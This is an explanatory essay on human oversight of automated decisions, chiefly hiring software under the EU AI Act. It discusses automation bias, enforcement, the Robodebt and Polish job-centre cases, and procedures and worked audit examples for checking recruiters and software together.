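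Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. However, EDRi, a digital rights group, suggests in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council now has to negotiate the final text, so the existing article remains in force.

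Rules elsewhere also depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring software independently audited for bias every year. The audit compares the software's results by sex, race and ethnicity, but does not cover what recruiters do with those results. Employers can fall outside the law if they give the software's output no more weight than other criteria.

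### Can authorities enforce a duty to be aware?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty to make people aware of automation bias just by putting a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They conclude that someone has to check whether the measures work. Checking is worthwhile because the professionals in the European experiment still made biased choices after reading a warning about discrimination.

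The Act also assigns the duty to the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. A provider can design a clear screen, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter must review and how much time and training she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers such as employers should share the duty to the extent that they control these causes. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, so deployers would have this duty only if a court accepted that interpretation.

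A breach would be hard to prove. A recruiter who accepts a recommendation to reject an immigrant may have relied on it blindly or considered the application and agreed, and one decision rarely shows which. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to overseers and the times recorded in the logs. Two hundred recommendations accepted in ten minutes would be fairly persuasive evidence that nobody had read the applications.

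Courts may also disagree about what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider whose fairness rule requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, women's rate is only 75% of men's, which breaks the rule. Yet inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such thresholds, so complying with the provider's rule would not settle whether a selection was lawful.

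A duty that targets only automation bias could encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. A recruiter might then deny an interview to an applicant whom the software rightly recommended, just to prove her independence. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people use AI, which would cover more than one kind of error. Authorities could more easily enforce requirements they can observe, such as enough time for each review, complete logs and test results.

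### Should a person review every decision?

The best argument for individual review is that software cannot anticipate every situation. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, gives the example of software that assesses welfare claims. A claimant's income records may conflict, or their hardship may be undocumented. Before the claimant loses any money, a caseworker can ask what happened. The call screeners in Pennsylvania often recognised wrong risk scores, which shows that professionals can sometimes review individual cases well.

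Human review also gives the person affected someone to reason with. An applicant who can explain a career gap to a recruiter may accept a rejection more readily, and may be able to correct a mistake. That is valuable even if review does not reduce the average difference between groups.

Ben Green, who conducted the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, argues against relying on such review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight they call for, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because a person seems to be in control. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification before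 the agency adopted the system.

The EDPS describes two cases that illustrate the problem. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume. In Poland, job centre advisers could override software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

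When such a system fails, the overseer may take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, an employer that gave a recruiter only 20 seconds per application could still blame her for missing the software's bias. The EDPS recommends investigating the workload, training and design as well as the actions of the person who made the final decision.

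Individual review is better suited to finding unusual facts than to detecting statistical bias. A reviewer who phones an applicant can learn that he was caring for his father, but the employer can find out whether the software ranks immigrants too low on average only by looking across many decisions.

In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan argued that bias is easier to find and repair in software. He compared two of his own studies. To detect racial discrimination by employers, he and Marianne Bertrand had to send thousands of fictitious applications over many months, and their results offered no simple way to change how recruiters behaved. The other study examined software that chose patients for extra medical help. Once the researchers had the software's scores and the patients' records, they could measure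 the bias directly.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score and had more active chronic conditions. The software predicted the cost of care, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black people made up 17.7% of the patients the software automatically selected, compared with an estimated 46.5% if selection had matched illness. When the researchers had the software predict health as well as cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

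The example also shows what repairing biased software requires. The researchers had access to the records, which outsiders often lack. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but was asked to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies also need an incentive to look for bias, particularly if their customers are satisfied. Finally, someone has to choose a better target for the software to predict. Software that predicts whom past recruiters hired, for example, will reproduce their preferences more closely as it becomes more accurate.

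Even perfectly repaired software does not prevent a prejudiced recruiter from overriding it. Rules therefore need to cover the recruiter and the software together.

### Procedures an employer could adopt

Each of the following procedures addresses a problem that researchers have observed, but few have been tested on professionals who oversee biased software.

| Procedure | Closest evidence | How direct is it? |
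|---|---|---|
| Independent first judgement | A randomised experiment in which it narrowed a racial gap in risk estimates | Fairly direct, but participants were members of the public |
| Fixed criteria | Studies of interviews, grading and hiring | Indirect, because most involved no algorithm |
| Written grounds for overrides | Research on making people justify decisions | Indirect |
| Logs of overrides by group | Field studies that found gaps in such records | Good for finding gaps, untested as a remedy |
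| Test cases with known bias | Airport security screening | Untested for prejudice |
| Audits of combined outcomes | Studies of courts, child protection and recruitment | Good for finding gaps, little evidence that audits narrow them |

*Written grounds* are most useful if they name a fact that the employer can check, such as "She confirmed that her foreign licence is valid here", rather than "not the right fit". But if only overrides need a reason, a busy recruiter can save time by following the software, so the employer could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the recruiter agreed with it.

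Logs need to record more than how often people follow the software. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, which assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Whether that rate is sensible or alarming depends on how often the recommendations were right. To find out, an auditor needs the officer's first judgement, the software's recommendation, the final decision and some later evidence of whether the officer or the software was right.

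Employers could model *test cases* on those used in airport security. Software there occasionally adds a fake weapon to an X-ray image and then tells the screener whether she spotted it. This keeps screeners alert to threats they would otherwise almost never see. Employers could similarly plant fictitious applications with algorithmic recommendations they know to be sound or biased.

Suppose a recruiter reviews 100 planted recommendations, 20 of them biased. If she rejects 12 of the biased ones (60%) and 8 of the 80 sound ones (10%), she is distinguishing between them fairly well. If she rejects 60% of both kinds, she is suspicious but isn't telling them apart. Bias is harder to spot than a weapon, though, because she can't tell from an application whether the software would have ranked it higher under another name. The employer should also plant matched applications, spaced well apart, and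 compare how she treats them.

The EDPS also suggests having two people judge a case without seeing each other's decision. The AI Act requires two people to verify matches from some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, with exceptions for police and border control. Two recruiters with the same prejudice would still make the same mistake, so adding a second reviewer does not remove the need to measure the results.

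### Auditing the recruiter and the software together

Suppose 100 natives and 100 immigrants apply, and half of each group could do the job well. The employer knows this because everyone took a work test whose results neither the software nor the recruiter saw. The software recommends 90 people for interview. The recruiter overrides the software on 24 applicants and still invites 90.

| | Natives | Immigrants | Everyone |
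|---|---|---|---|
| **Software alone** | | | |
| Suitable people invited | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65 of 100 |
| Unsuitable people invited | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 25 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **After overrides** | | | |
| Suitable people invited | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Unsuitable people invited | 17 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 72% | 75% |

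The overrides made decisions more accurate overall and within each group, but they widened the gap in wrongful rejections from 10 to 40 percentage points. The software had wrongly rejected 30% of suitable natives and 40% of suitable immigrants. After the overrides, these figures were 10% and 50%.

A count of overrides would not have revealed this, because the recruiter made 12 in each group. She invited 12 natives whom the software had rejected, 10 of them suitable, and rejected 12 immigrants whom it had recommended, 5 of them suitable. The log must therefore also record whether each override invited or rejected the candidate.

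Two-thirds of the increase in the gap came from suitable natives whose rejections she overrode. Complaints would be unlikely to reveal this, since no immigrant would know that she had given natives a second chance. The auditor might find from her written grounds that she had phoned natives, but not immigrants, about their career gaps. The employer could then tell her to phone everyone with a career gap, which might preserve the gain in accuracy and extend it to immigrants. Forbidding overrides would return the gap to 10 points but lose the gain in accuracy.

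Real audits will be less conclusive. Most employers do not know how well the people they rejected would have performed. They could give a work test to a random sample of them, but the test could be biased too. With 50 suitable people in each group, the software's original gap of 10 points could also easily be due to chance, so the employer would need to combine data from several hiring rounds before blaming the software.

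### Testing oversight before relying on it

An audit finds harm after it has happened. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine on the draft AI Act recommended that the law require randomised trials of human oversight before a high-risk system could be sold, and that nobody use a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The final Act does not expressly require such trials. The EDPS has since called for standard measures of how well overseers perform, which would make results easier to compare.

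A trial could randomly assign applications to the software alone, recruiters alone, or recruiters with the software. The applications could be fictitious, to avoid experimenting on real applicants. Suppose recruiters normally accept 80% of biased recommendations and a new procedure would reduce this to 70%. Researchers would need about 290 biased recommendations under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if each recruiter judged many of them. A software company could run a trial this large more easily than a firm that hires five people a year.

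But a company's trial might not predict what happens at its customers' offices, where recruiters have different workloads, priorities and prejudices. Providers could test whether oversight can work under stated conditions, such as five minutes per application, and large employers could repeat the test with their own staff. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers will want to impose such costly tests on every high-risk system. Lawmakers could start with the systems that affect the most people or whose mistakes are hardest to reverse.

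Regulators also need to know how recruiters decide without the software. Suppose natives are 5 percentage points more likely than equally qualified immigrants to get an interview when recruiters use the software, but 12 points more likely when recruiters decide alone. The combined process is still biased, so the rule proposed in The Parliament Magazine could block the software. Immigrants would then be worse off unless the employer also changed how its recruiters decide.
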